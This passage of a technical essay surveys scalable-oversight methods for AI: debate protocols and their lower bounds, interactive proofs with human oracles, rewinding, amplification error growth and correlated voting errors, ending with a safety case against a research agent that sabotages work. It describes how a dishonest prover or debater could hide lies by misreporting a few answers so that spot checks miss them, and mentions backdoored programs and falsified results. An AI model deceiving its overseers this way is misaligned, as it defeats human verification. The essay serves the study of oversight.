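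Larger trees don't help much. Each extra round multiplies the number of leaves by $q$ and the size limit by about ρ², because the limit contains $1/\eta^2$ and η shrinks by a factor of ρ per round. The limit can therefore fall below the computation needed for exhaustive checking only if ρ² is less than $q$. For ρ = 4, this requires at least 17 subclaims per step, which makes the factor $2^{3q}$ alone exceed $2 \times 10^{15}$. With ε = 0.01, hidden constants of one and $n$ operations per leaf, the most favourable width is 54 subclaims. At that width, the limit drops below the computation needed for exhaustive checking only after 114 rounds, when the tree has about $10^{197}$ leaves.

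The factor $2^{3q}$ is part of an upper bound. It appears because the proof has the estimator write out a probability for each of the $2^q$ possible patterns of answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the estimator has to be large, but the theorem doesn't show that it can be small enough to build.

The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find the estimator. It starts from uniform probabilities and corrects them whenever the prover could distinguish them from the truth, but each correction requires the true answers to the subclaims, which take exponential time to compute. In practice, the estimator has to come from ordinary training, and Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that their trained agents learned degenerate strategies instead.

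### Sampling the subclaims

A newer protocol removes most of this overhead. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) noticed in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the corrected definition of stability is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a known quantity in complexity theory that measures how easily someone could overturn a conclusion while changing each input only rarely.

Suppose the proponent claims that most of 99 published studies support some statement, and marks 66 of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most 49 studies support the statement, so at least 17 of the 66 marks are wrong. An opponent who knows nothing about the studies can therefore choose one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or roughly one in four, of picking a wrong one.

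For other rules, the opponent gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least one. It chooses the weights with the smallest sum, ρ. In the example, each of the 66 studies gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. The opponent then draws a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the proponent's claim is false, the proponent's wrong answers have a total weight of at least one, so the draw hits one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. A simple formula gives the weights for a vote, but for an arbitrary rule the opponent has to solve an optimisation problem that can have up to $2^q$ constraints.

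The debate itself is short, lasting $d$ rounds. In each round, the proponent breaks its claim into subclaims and commits to an answer to each, and these answers must together imply the claim. If ρ is above a limit set in advance, the proponent loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent draws a subclaim, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After the last round, a human checks the proponent's answer to the last subclaim drawn. If the proponent's claim in a round is false, its answer to the drawn subclaim is also false with probability at least 1/ρ, so the opponent catches a dishonest proponent with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. An honest proponent whose argument stays within the limit never loses.

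This is a stronger guarantee than the one for prover-estimator debate because it applies to each false claim in the worst case, not just on average over many questions. If the proponent has no stable argument for one question in a hundred, it loses on that question but the guarantee still holds for the other 99, so the condition of 2.4 failures per million no longer applies. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning each side does best by following the protocol no matter what the other side does. The opponent can be much weaker than the proponent, as long as it understands the structure of the argument well enough to draw from it.

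With 99 subclaims per step, five rounds and ρ = 4, the full tree has $99^5$ leaves, or about 9.5 billion. One debate catches a false claim with probability at least $4^{-5}$, or one in 1,024. Li and colleagues repeat the debate on the order of $\rho^d \log n$ times. Catching a false claim with 99% probability takes 4,714 runs, and reducing the chance of a miss to one in a million takes about 14,000.

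The proponent answers 495 subclaims per run, or 2.3 million over 4,714 runs, which is about 4,000 times fewer than the number of leaves. The protocol even saves some human work in the smaller tree with eight subclaims per step, where the same 4,714 runs are fewer than the 32,768 leaves. Given enough rounds, it can save work whenever ρ is below $q$, whereas the limit for prover-estimator debate required ρ² below $q$.

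Every run that goes to the end requires one human judgement, though. At a minute each, the 4,714 judgements needed to settle one question take nearly 80 hours. An opponent that can predict the judge's answers could do the sampling privately and present only the flaw it finds. But a developer who runs each training debate only once may, in the worst case, reward a false answer 1,023 times out of 1,024.

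### A matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol of this type could be much cheaper. Take a tree in which every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and no two leaves ask the same question. Anyone who checks only $m$ leaves must look at some of them less often than others. It is then possible to place errors that overturn the conclusion where the checker will find one with probability at most $m/\rho^d$. To be right with 95% probability whether or not such errors are present, the checker needs at least

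$$m \ge 0.9 \cdot \rho^d$$

answers, which is 922 for ρ = 4 and five rounds. The sampling protocol reaches 95% with 3,067. The lower bound has no hidden constant and already applies at this size, so a cleverer proof could save at most a factor of about three here.

The bound counts all the questions that the opponent and the judge ask, including those for which the opponent only predicts the human answer. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with the bound even though it needs only one human judgement, because its opponent may have to go through all 9.5 billion leaves to find the error.

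The lower bound assumes that the human oracle is a black box. Some results on interactive proofs avoid such limits by using the inner workings of the computation. Doing this with people would require something like reading the code behind their judgements. Li and colleagues think that is implausible, but they hope a milder relaxation of the black-box assumption could work.

### Which arguments are robust

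For conclusions that need at least $k$ true subclaims, ρ is easy to work out. If the proponent marks $t$ subclaims as true, then at least $t-k+1$ of the marks must be wrong to overturn the conclusion, and

$$\rho = \frac{t}{t-k+1}.$$

With 99 subclaims at each step and five rounds, this gives:

| The conclusion needs | Marked as true | ρ | $\rho^5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one subclaim | 1 | 1 | 1 |
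| a majority | 99 | 1.98 | 30 |
| a majority | 66 | 3.9 | 880 |
| a majority | 60 | 5.5 | 4,800 |
| a majority | 50 | 50 | 310 million |
| every subclaim | 99 | 99 | 9.5 billion |

An argument has a low ρ when it would still hold without some of its evidence. An argument that rests on a narrow majority has a ρ about as high as a proof in which every step has to be right. For such a proof, $\rho^d$ is the number of leaves, so debate saves nothing over exhaustive checking. The false argument about RSA-2048 has the same structure, because every range has to be free of factors. With a limit of ρ = 4, the dishonest debater would lose as soon as it presented its eight ranges, but so would an honest debater with an eight-step proof.

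The table also shows an asymmetry that is awkward for oversight. The proponent needs only one example to establish that a program contains a backdoor, so ρ is 1, but has to vouch for every part of the program to establish that it contains none, so ρ is the number of parts.

In a comment on the first version of prover-estimator debate, Barnes objected that it excluded any argument in which errors add up, such as a proof that needs every step, and that it did not solve the examples she and Christiano had started from. The later definition admits these arguments, but in a way that makes them useless in large debates. Barnes thinks honest debaters may often be able to find more robust arguments, and suspects that the people in her own experiments relied too little on independent lines of evidence. She also sees exceptions. For example, a model that has learned to translate a language without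 any human translations may get a sentence's meaning right but have no compact, robust argument for it.

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a code change that puts all the logic into one giant function, which probably contains bugs that even its author couldn't locate. In prover-estimator debate, a prover would do better to give a more robust argument, such as one based on many tests, so that the code still looks sound if a few of them prove little.

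Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed constructing stable arguments by backing each human judgement with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. Under the corrected definition, a vote lowers ρ only at the step where it takes place. A step above it that needs all 99 of its subclaims still has ρ = 99. Voting is also unsound unless the pieces of evidence are independent. If all 99 studies used the same faulty data set, the proponent could describe each one correctly, survive every check, and still be wrong. Someone has to notice the shared data set, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge can reliably do that even with three pieces of evidence.

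## Can impractical proof protocols become usable?

Debate works only if at least one of the two models argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on this. They ask whether a person could check a single untrusted model, with no opponent to expose its lies.

Complexity theorists have studied a version of this question since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, some of them random, and then accepts or rejects. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover may convince it of a false one except with small probability. Early protocols of this kind required too much computation to be practical, but blockchains now use their descendants, so the huge numbers in the debate theorems might also come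 down.

### Random numbers in place of an opponent

In the debate about primes, the opponent pointed to the half of the range whose count was false. A verifier without an opponent could pick a half at random in each round, but it would follow the false count through all 20 rounds only about once in a million attempts.

Interactive proofs use algebra to do much better. The two parties rewrite the computation as a polynomial that gives the usual results when every input bit is 0 or 1 but can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as 5,823. In each round, the prover sends a one-variable polynomial describing how the count depends on the next bit, and the verifier replaces that bit with a random number. Two different polynomials of degree three agree at most at three points. If the verifier draws from about $2^{61}$ numbers, a false polynomial almost always has a false value at the random point,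 and the prover must defend that value in the next round. Over 20 rounds, the chance that a false count goes undetected is at most $60/2^{61}$, or about 3 in $10^{17}$. At the end, the verifier evaluates the original polynomial once, at the random numbers it chose.

That last step fails if the computation consults people. A person can say whether clause 7 of a contract is fair, but the polynomial would also need a value for a clause whose number has 5,823 in place of a binary digit, and no such clause exists. A proof system "relativises" if it still works when the computation consults an arbitrary black box. The classical theorem about single provers does not relativise, but debate does, because its judge asks the black box only real questions.

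No cleverer protocol can solve this in general. A succinct argument is a proof that takes far less work to check than redoing the computation, and that only has to resist cheaters with limited computing power. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that succinct arguments are impossible for computations that query a random black box, even if the verifier can ask the prover questions. For example, a computation might ask people a million yes-or-no questions and output whether the number of yes answers is odd. A prover can reverse the output by misreporting one answer, and a verifier who checks a thousand answers at random will miss the lie 99.9% of the time.

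### Spot checks on robust computations

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the problem to robust computations, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. They argue that this restriction is natural because people make mistakes anyway, so a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse means little.

They model the task as a circuit of logic gates, some of which query the human oracle. The circuit is β-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction β of the oracle's answers are wrong. A wrong answer can change which questions come next, so an answer counts as wrong if it differs from what the oracle would say to the question actually asked.

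Their simplest protocol for such circuits works like this:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question and answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so it can't change any entry later.
2. The prover gives an ordinary succinct proof that the computation produces the claimed output if the listed answers are right. People play no part in this step, because their answers are now just data.
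3. The verifier picks $2/\beta$ entries at random, the prover reveals them, and people answer those questions. The verifier rejects if any answer differs.

Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a statement, and the prover claims that most do not. It has to misreport at least 17 studies, so 25 random checks expose it with at least 99% probability. With a million studies in the same proportions, 26 checks are enough.

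The fingerprint protects only against provers that cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also have a version that resists provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier has to work harder. If no question depends on an earlier answer, its running time is proportional to

$$\beta N D + \frac{1}{\beta} + n,$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the number of human questions, $D$ the depth of the circuit and $n$ the length of the input. For a million questions, a depth of 20 and β = 0.16, the first term is 3.2 million, so reading all the answers would be quicker. A computation that tolerates 16% wrong answers also tolerates 0.02%, so the verifier can run the protocol with a smaller β. The sum is smallest at about β = 1/4,500, where the first two terms are about 4,500 each. But the number of human answers then rises from around six to around 4,500, again before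 constants and logarithms.

The theorems guarantee only that the prover's running time is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit. If the running time grew with the square of the circuit's size, a circuit of a billion gates would take $10^{18}$ steps.

Another protocol in the same paper shows how much algebraic structure in the oracle helps. If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, the verifier needs only one query, and the computation does not have to be robust. A database can be extended to such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to do this when the oracle is a person.

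### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient way to stop the prover from changing its list. A developer who runs a model can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The model then can't adapt its second answer to the first question. Barnes and colleagues used copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other for much the same purpose.

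In the new protocol, the prover computes the full record of the computation, including the human answers, and encodes it so that the encodings of any two different records differ in many places. The prover does not send the encoding to the verifier. Instead, the verifier reads a few symbols of it, restoring the prover's state before each one, and checks that they fit a valid computation. It then samples some of the human answers, as in the earlier protocol.

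This needs no cryptography, and the guarantee holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. The prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the circuit. The verifier must process the circuit once in advance, but after that its work depends almost entirely on the lengths of the input and output and on $1/\beta$. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the developer doesn't rewind.

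Guan and colleagues replaced the human oracle with a small neural network, the judge from Irving and colleagues' debate experiment. The network guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels and is right on 59.4% of random views. Each circuit runs the network on many random views of one image and outputs whether most of the guesses match a candidate digit. The number of views ranges from 256 to 67 million.

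The median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size. The verifier samples the smallest number of answers $t$ for which

$$(1-\beta)^t \le 2^{-41},$$

which is 77 for β = 0.31. The medians over about 50 images were:

| Views in the circuit | Oracle queries by the verifier | Direct evaluation | Verifier's time, relative to direct | Prover's time, relative to direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
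| 256 | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 µs | 46× | 117× |
| 1.05 million | 76 | 238 µs | 4.0× | 65× |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 953 µs | 1.2× | 61× |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 3.8 ms | 0.39× | 59× |
| 67.1 million | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12× | 59× |

Verification becomes faster than direct evaluation at about seven million views. At the largest size, it saves the verifier about 14 milliseconds but takes the prover 0.9 seconds.

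These times make the protocol look worse than it would with a slower oracle. The researchers computed the network's guesses in advance, so direct evaluation only has to look them up, at 0.23 nanoseconds each. If a person took one minute to give each answer, direct evaluation of the largest circuit would take 128 years of continuous work, while the verifier's 80 queries would take 80 minutes.

However, the prover also needs all 67 million answers. If people were the oracle, it would have to predict their answers, and the verifier rejects after a single mismatch. A model that predicts people correctly 99% of the time would pass 76 checks in only 47% of runs. Tolerating up to five mismatches would let it pass more than 99.9% of the time, but would also raise the chance of accepting a false claim from less than one in a trillion to about two in ten million. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive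 Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes the same tradeoff for human verifiers who sometimes make mistakes. In its model, every extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but a true claim more likely to fail.

Guan and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and list severe limitations. For a simple majority vote, the verifier doesn't need a prover, because it could estimate the result by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol is useful only when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the tested circuits do neither. The researchers also picked images whose smallest circuit had a robustness of at least 1/8, and they drew the views at random, whereas a debater would choose the most misleading ones. They didn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state, although a real model's state takes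 time to copy.

Guan and colleagues' other experiment tests only the proof machinery, without an oracle. It uses Flock, a recent cryptographic system for proving that a computer evaluated a standard hash function correctly. When they replaced Flock's cryptography with rewinding, the prover became about twice as fast, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 at the largest size. Part of the gain comes from a lower security level, which rewinding allows because a rewound model gets only one attempt, in front of the verifier, while someone attacking a published proof can retry in private until a forgery works.

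### From the age of the universe to seconds

Flock belongs to a family of proof systems that were once far less practical than anything in the debate literature. In the 1990s, theorists showed how to encode the record of a computation as a probabilistically checkable proof, which a verifier can test by reading three randomly chosen bits. Walfish and Blumberg (2015), in *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, estimate that generating such a proof by the original methods would have taken longer than the age of the universe, even for a simple computation.

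From about 2007, better encodings and careful engineering made these protocols around a trillion times faster. Even so, Walfish and Blumberg called the systems of 2015 "basically toys". An ordinary computer multiplied two 128 × 128 matrices in 3.5 milliseconds, less time than any of the systems needed just to verify the result. Most provers were several orders of magnitude slower than plain execution. The best ones, which handled only computations with a very regular structure, were 10 to 100 times slower, comparable to the 60-fold overhead in the digit experiment.

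The next large drop is well documented for Ethereum, a blockchain whose validators currently check each block of transactions by running it again. Kadianakis (2025) reports in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, an Ethereum Foundation blog post, that the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost fell 45-fold. By December 2025, provers could handle 99% of blocks in under ten seconds on the target hardware. The hardware needed is still substantial. Succinct reports in *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* that it proved 99.7% of blocks within 12 seconds on 16 high-end graphics cards. The Block's *Ethereum devs plan Layer 1 zkEVM rollout* describes a plan to let validators check three short proofs per block instead of running the block, which would be optional at first.

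Some of these systems reached their security targets only by relying on unproved conjectures, and Kadianakis reports that mathematicians have since disproved several of those conjectures. A system advertised at 100 bits of security might have only 80, so an attack would take about a million times less computation. A forged proof would let an attacker create money from nothing, so the foundation set a target of 128 bits of security that doesn't depend on such conjectures by the end of 2026.

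Older systems have problems too. Tornado Cash, an application that hides who is sending money to whom, has used succinct proofs for years. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 the foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds because today's computers can attack the cryptography behind the application. The Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets are safe. Guan and colleagues had already argued that oversight should not depend on cryptographic assumptions that AI may soon overturn.

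### How far the comparison holds

The history is good reason to expect the prover's overhead to fall. The factor of 60 comes from arithmetic on encoded data, which engineers have spent two decades making more efficient, and the rewinding protocol already reuses components from deployed systems.

Reducing proof overhead does not remove the need for human answers. A block of Ethereum transactions is not robust, since one altered payment changes the result, but succinct proofs can still verify it because every step is exact and has an algebraic form. With people in the loop, the verifier can learn what a person would say only by asking. In the digit experiment, even a proof system with no overhead would need about 76 queries for the same level of certainty, or 13 for 99% certainty.

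Thirteen is few because a single vote with a wide margin is about as robust as a computation can be. Robustness falls quickly when votes feed into further votes. In a five-level argument where every level is a 66-to-33 vote, a prover can reverse the conclusion by misreporting 1.4 million of the 9.5 billion answers at the bottom level. A random check finds a misreported answer about once in 6,700 attempts, so a 99% chance of catching the prover takes about 31,000 human answers. The lower bound that Li and colleagues proved for recursive debate grows exponentially with depth for the same reason.

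Many tasks are even less robust. Chen and colleagues open with the example of a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If one of the contract's 1,000 passages is bad, the prover needs to lie about only one answer, and the verifier has to check 990 passages to have a 99% chance of catching the lie.

Chen and colleagues suggest making such tasks robust through redundancy, for example by taking the majority answer of several people. Suppose eleven people judge each of 1,000 passages, and all eleven would notice the flaw. The prover then has to misreport six answers to hide it, and the verifier needs to check about 5,900 of the 11,000 answers. The majority vote protects against careless readers, but it requires six times as many checks as without the redundancy. Chen and colleagues say it is an open problem which realistic tasks are robust enough.

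A developer could avoid the black box by replacing people with a reward model, a neural network trained to predict their judgements. Its weights are known, so an ordinary succinct proof could cover all its verdicts, and the computation would not need to be robust. But the proof would only certify the reward model's outputs, including its mistakes. The protocols with human oracles have a milder version of this problem. As Zhang and colleagues point out, they define correctness by people's judgements, so they can't detect an error that people would also make.

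Every protocol in this family also requires someone to write the task down as a computation before the proof begins. For a block of transactions, that computation is the Ethereum software. For the research paper that an AI agent sends back after twelve hours, someone would have to specify which questions to ask people and how to combine their answers into a verdict. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any similar protocol could work for tasks that nobody knows how to specify in this way.

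## Does amplification stay accurate over many steps?

In amplification, the person chooses the subquestions along the way, so no one has to write the whole task down in advance. To compare two designs for a public transit system, for example, the person might ask one copy of a model about costs, another about risks and a third about who would use each design.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training algorithm called iterated amplification. It involves a person H, a model X that at first answers at random, and a second model H′ that learns to imitate the person. Four processes run in parallel:

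1. H takes a question, puts a series of subquestions to X, and answers the original question in light of X's replies.
2. H′ trains on records of what H asked and concluded.
3. H′ takes over the person's role and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains to give those answers directly, without any subquestions. This step is called distillation.

At first, the team gives good answers only to questions H can settle alone. Once X has learned to answer those, the team can handle slightly harder ones, and so on.

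### Experiments since 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five puzzles. In one of them, X received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to predict where an item would end up after up to 63 shuffles. To find an item's position after 40 shuffles, H asks where it is after 20, then where an item starting there would be after 20 more. A short hand-written program acted as H, and it always received correct answers to the simplest questions, such as where a single shuffle puts an item.

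X learned all five puzzles with at most a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification called on H only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle. Accuracy fell with each level, however. The team was slightly less accurate than X was one level down, because it needed several correct subanswers at once, and X was always less accurate than the team it imitated. In the shuffling puzzle, these losses occurred over five levels. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks.

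Later work with language models has mostly used parts of the scheme. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) presents models of up to 70 billion parameters trained by "iterated distillation and amplification", and *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extends this to 671 billion. In both, amplification means letting the model compute for longer, for example by reasoning at length or sampling several answers. Nobody splits questions by hand, and the company reports benchmark scores but no error rate per round. These models are evidence that repeated amplification and distillation can improve capabilities, but not that the process preserves a person's judgement.

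*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a system that splits a task into a tree of small decisions. The user picks or ranks options, and the system applies those preferences to the rest of the tree. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) covers tasks that don't split easily. Its method relies on experts who can each rule out wrong answers in their own field, even if none can confirm the right one.

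### What is proved about the limit

If X imitated the team perfectly, it would answer like a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* calls this ideal HCH, an acronym of the post's title. A commenter on the post points out that nobody can literally build HCH, since it is the limit of infinitely many training steps.

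The theorems about HCH concern which problems it could solve. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, the corresponding class for debate. A stronger version of HCH, in which messages can point to texts of any length, can solve every problem that a computer can solve at all.

In the proof, when the person is asked for the state of a computation after step $i$, they ask for the state and a few nearby memory cells after step $i-1$, then apply one rule. For a computation of a million steps, the chain of questions is a million levels deep. In training, correct answers would move up the chain by one level per round, so X would need about a million rounds of perfect imitation.

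*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which contains the earlier proofs, assumes a model that is optimal in this sense. One commenter objects that no physical machine could be optimal, so safety arguments about optimal models may not apply to any model that exists. Another replies that it is still useful to know what an optimal model would do. Such results can justify discarding schemes that fail even with an optimal model, but they don't provide an error rate for an imperfect one.

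The theorems also treat the person as an algorithm that follows its strategy exactly. It remains a conjecture that real people consulting each other in this way would reach good conclusions, or that the result would reflect their considered judgement. Christiano left both questions open, and guessed that HCH built by imitation would probably be less capable than the underlying learning system.

### How errors multiply

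With eight subquestions per step and five steps, as in the earlier debate example, a question rests on 32,768 answers at the bottom. If each is wrong with probability 1 in 10,000, the expected number of errors is about 3.3. When the conclusion needs every answer, the least stable kind of argument, the chance of getting it right is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{32{,}768} \approx e^{-3.28} \approx 3.8\%.$$

This assumes that nobody makes a mistake when combining the answers. If the 4,681 combining steps have the same error rate, the chance falls to 2.4%.

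Running the whole process three times and taking a majority vote makes things worse, since two of the three runs would have to be right, which happens only 0.4% of the time. Voting on every small answer works much better. If the voters' mistakes are independent, the chance that all 32,768 majority answers are right is:

| Error rate per answer | One answer | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
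|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.8% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 | 91% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 0.006% | 72% | 98.9% |

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this idea on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. A small language model made each move in a separate call, in which it saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The system kept sampling until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability $p$, the chance of completing all $s$ steps without an error is at least

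$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives about a 35% chance of success for a lead of two votes and 99.9% for a lead of three. The experiment used a lead of three, and the system made no errors. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four. The formula has no hidden constant, and its guarantee holds at realistic scale as long as the errors are independent.

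### When the voters share their mistakes

Even in the Hanoi puzzle, the errors weren't fully independent. Meyerson and colleagues expected that, if errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two steps. They found many more such steps when they accepted long or badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers removed much of the excess, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting. The given strategy also determined a single correct move at every step, whereas few questions in a transit plan have an answer fixed in this way.

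Even a small share of repeatable errors limits how much voting can help. Suppose the error rate is 1 in 10,000, but a tenth of the errors come from questions that the model gets wrong every time. A tree of 32,768 answers then contains 0.33 such questions on average. The system's chance of getting every answer right can't exceed 72%, however many votes it collects. If all the errors are of this kind, the chance stays at 3.8%.

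Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, describe the general rule. As the number of samples from one model grows, the vote converges on the model's most common answer to that question, right or wrong. They tested 13 small models, most of which had to answer before reasoning. On school mathematics problems, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 samples was right 54.4% of the time. Voting captured almost none of the difference. If $r$ is the correlation between errors, $N$ voters are worth about

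$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

independent ones, which never exceeds $1/r$. At a correlation of 0.9, thirty voters are worth 1.1.

Mixing different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that almost all pairs of models agree on wrong answers more often than they would by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model.

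### Training on the last round's answers

Training never builds the full tree. X learns each level from a team of its earlier copies, which adds another source of error because X doesn't reproduce the team's answers perfectly. Suppose people answer the simplest questions and combine the subanswers without mistakes, but in each round X miscopies one answer in 10,000. If every question needs all eight subanswers, the upper limit on X's error rate is eight times the previous round's limit plus 0.01%. It rises from 0.01% after the first round to 0.09%, 0.73%, 5.9% and 47% after the fifth. Asking more copies of X helps little, since they all have the same weights and tend to repeat the same mistakes.

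A developer can measure the copying error without asking people by comparing X with the team, using H′ in place of the person. But the measurement has to hold in every round, so to be 99% confident about all five, the developer can allow each round a failure probability of 0.2%. To show that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the developer then needs about 62,000 test questions per round with no disagreements, compared with 46,000 if there were only one round.

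Covering every round therefore takes little effort, but the result is only an average over the test questions. If the subquestions that matter in the next round make up 1% of the test, X could get one in a hundred of them wrong and still pass. In the 2018 experiments, the training questions covered all the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues write that the designer would have to construct such a set for realistic tasks.

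The closest finite-sample bound comes from a neighbouring problem. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, study a classifier that labels slightly unfamiliar data, trains on its own labels, and repeats this for $T$ rounds. Their bound on the final error is, at best,

$$2^{T+1}\left(e_0 + \frac{4BR + \sqrt{2\ln(2T/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $e_0$ is the initial error, $n$ the number of examples per round, and $BR$ the typical size of the data relative to the margin that separates the two classes. The number of rounds inside the logarithm is the price of a guarantee that covers all of them, and it is small. The factor $2^{T+1}$ is much more expensive. With $e_0$ = 0.0001, $BR$ = 1, δ = 0.01 and a million examples per round, the bound is 50% after five rounds and vacuous after six.

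Better proofs can't remove the exponential growth in general, because Kumar and colleagues construct cases where the error doubles every two rounds even with unlimited data. But for the same procedure, *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) proves an error bound that grows only linearly with the number of rounds. Neither result covers amplification, where the labels come from a team that is better than the model it trains.

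In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained small models on their own answers to increasingly hard problems, and found that the models stayed accurate in some cases but not in others. When digits were written in reverse order, a model that had learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits went on to add 100-digit numbers with almost no errors. When digits were written in the usual order, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds as the model trained on its mistakes from earlier rounds. Further training also made the models less likely to correct wrong answers they had already trained on.

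For multiplication, Lee and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and kept only the answers on which at least four agreed. For products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, this raised the accuracy of the training labels from 31% to 93.3%. When they also filtered out answers that were too short, the models multiplied nine-digit numbers almost perfectly after 31 rounds. But the remaining 6.7% of the five-digit and six-digit labels were wrong even though at least four models agreed on them. Models with independent errors would almost never agree on the same wrong answer, because a product of this size has so many possible wrong answers, so the models must have shared some mistakes.

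### Christiano's remedy and its conditions

Christiano foresaw in 2016 that repeated amplification would make a small failure rate grow, so he proposed alternating it with a step called reliability amplification. Three copies of the agent discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals are acceptable. The group acts well if at most one copy has gone wrong and the other two can recognise a good proposal. The failure rate then falls from ε to roughly 3ε², while an amplification step with eight subquestions raises it only from ε to about 8ε.

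The combination converges only if the initial error rate is low enough. With eight subquestions followed by a vote of three, the break-even rate is about 0.56%. Starting from 1 in 10,000, one round reduces the error rate to about 2 in a million, and the next reduces it to less than one in a billion. Starting from 1%, the error rate rises to 1.7%, 4.5%, 23% and 95% over four rounds. Distillation also keeps the amount of computation manageable, because each training question needs 24 calls to X per round, whereas a full five-level tree with three votes per answer would need eight million.

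Christiano's model of failure is the weak point because it assumes that an agent has a small chance of going wrong on any question. A network that is wrong 60% of the time on a particular question is wrong 65% of the time after a majority vote of three. Christiano treated questions that a network usually gets wrong as a separate problem, but distillation is likely to produce them. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that voting also helps less as repeated self-training makes a model more accurate. The vote therefore needs separately trained models, as in the multiplication experiment, and the error rate on the hardest relevant question, not the average, has to stay below 0.56%.

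Christiano also pointed out that voting can fail on open-ended questions. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random, the good copies will rarely agree, so a vote can't identify the bad answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a newer method based on the probabilities the models assign to an answer, so they don't have to pick the same one. The method can decline to answer, and it guarantees safety only if more than half of the models are good and overlap enough in the answers they might give. If all the models give the bad answer the same 1% chance, the method can't detect that it is bad.

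*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a further safeguard, in which the team inspects X whenever training changes it. This could catch a model that copied the team badly, but it is less likely to catch an error the team already makes, since the team is a person and copies of X.

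## Does training produce the honest debaters that the theorems describe?

The debate theorems describe two models that already play the game well. A developer starts with a model that doesn't and trains it by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch of debates. Buhl and colleagues set out what would have to be true for this to make a system safe. Their paper sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is the research agent in the sealed data centre, and the main danger is that it sabotages research, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four claims:

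1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate equilibrium of the game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment because the debates and the retraining continue.
4. The agent can't cause serious harm with so few errors.

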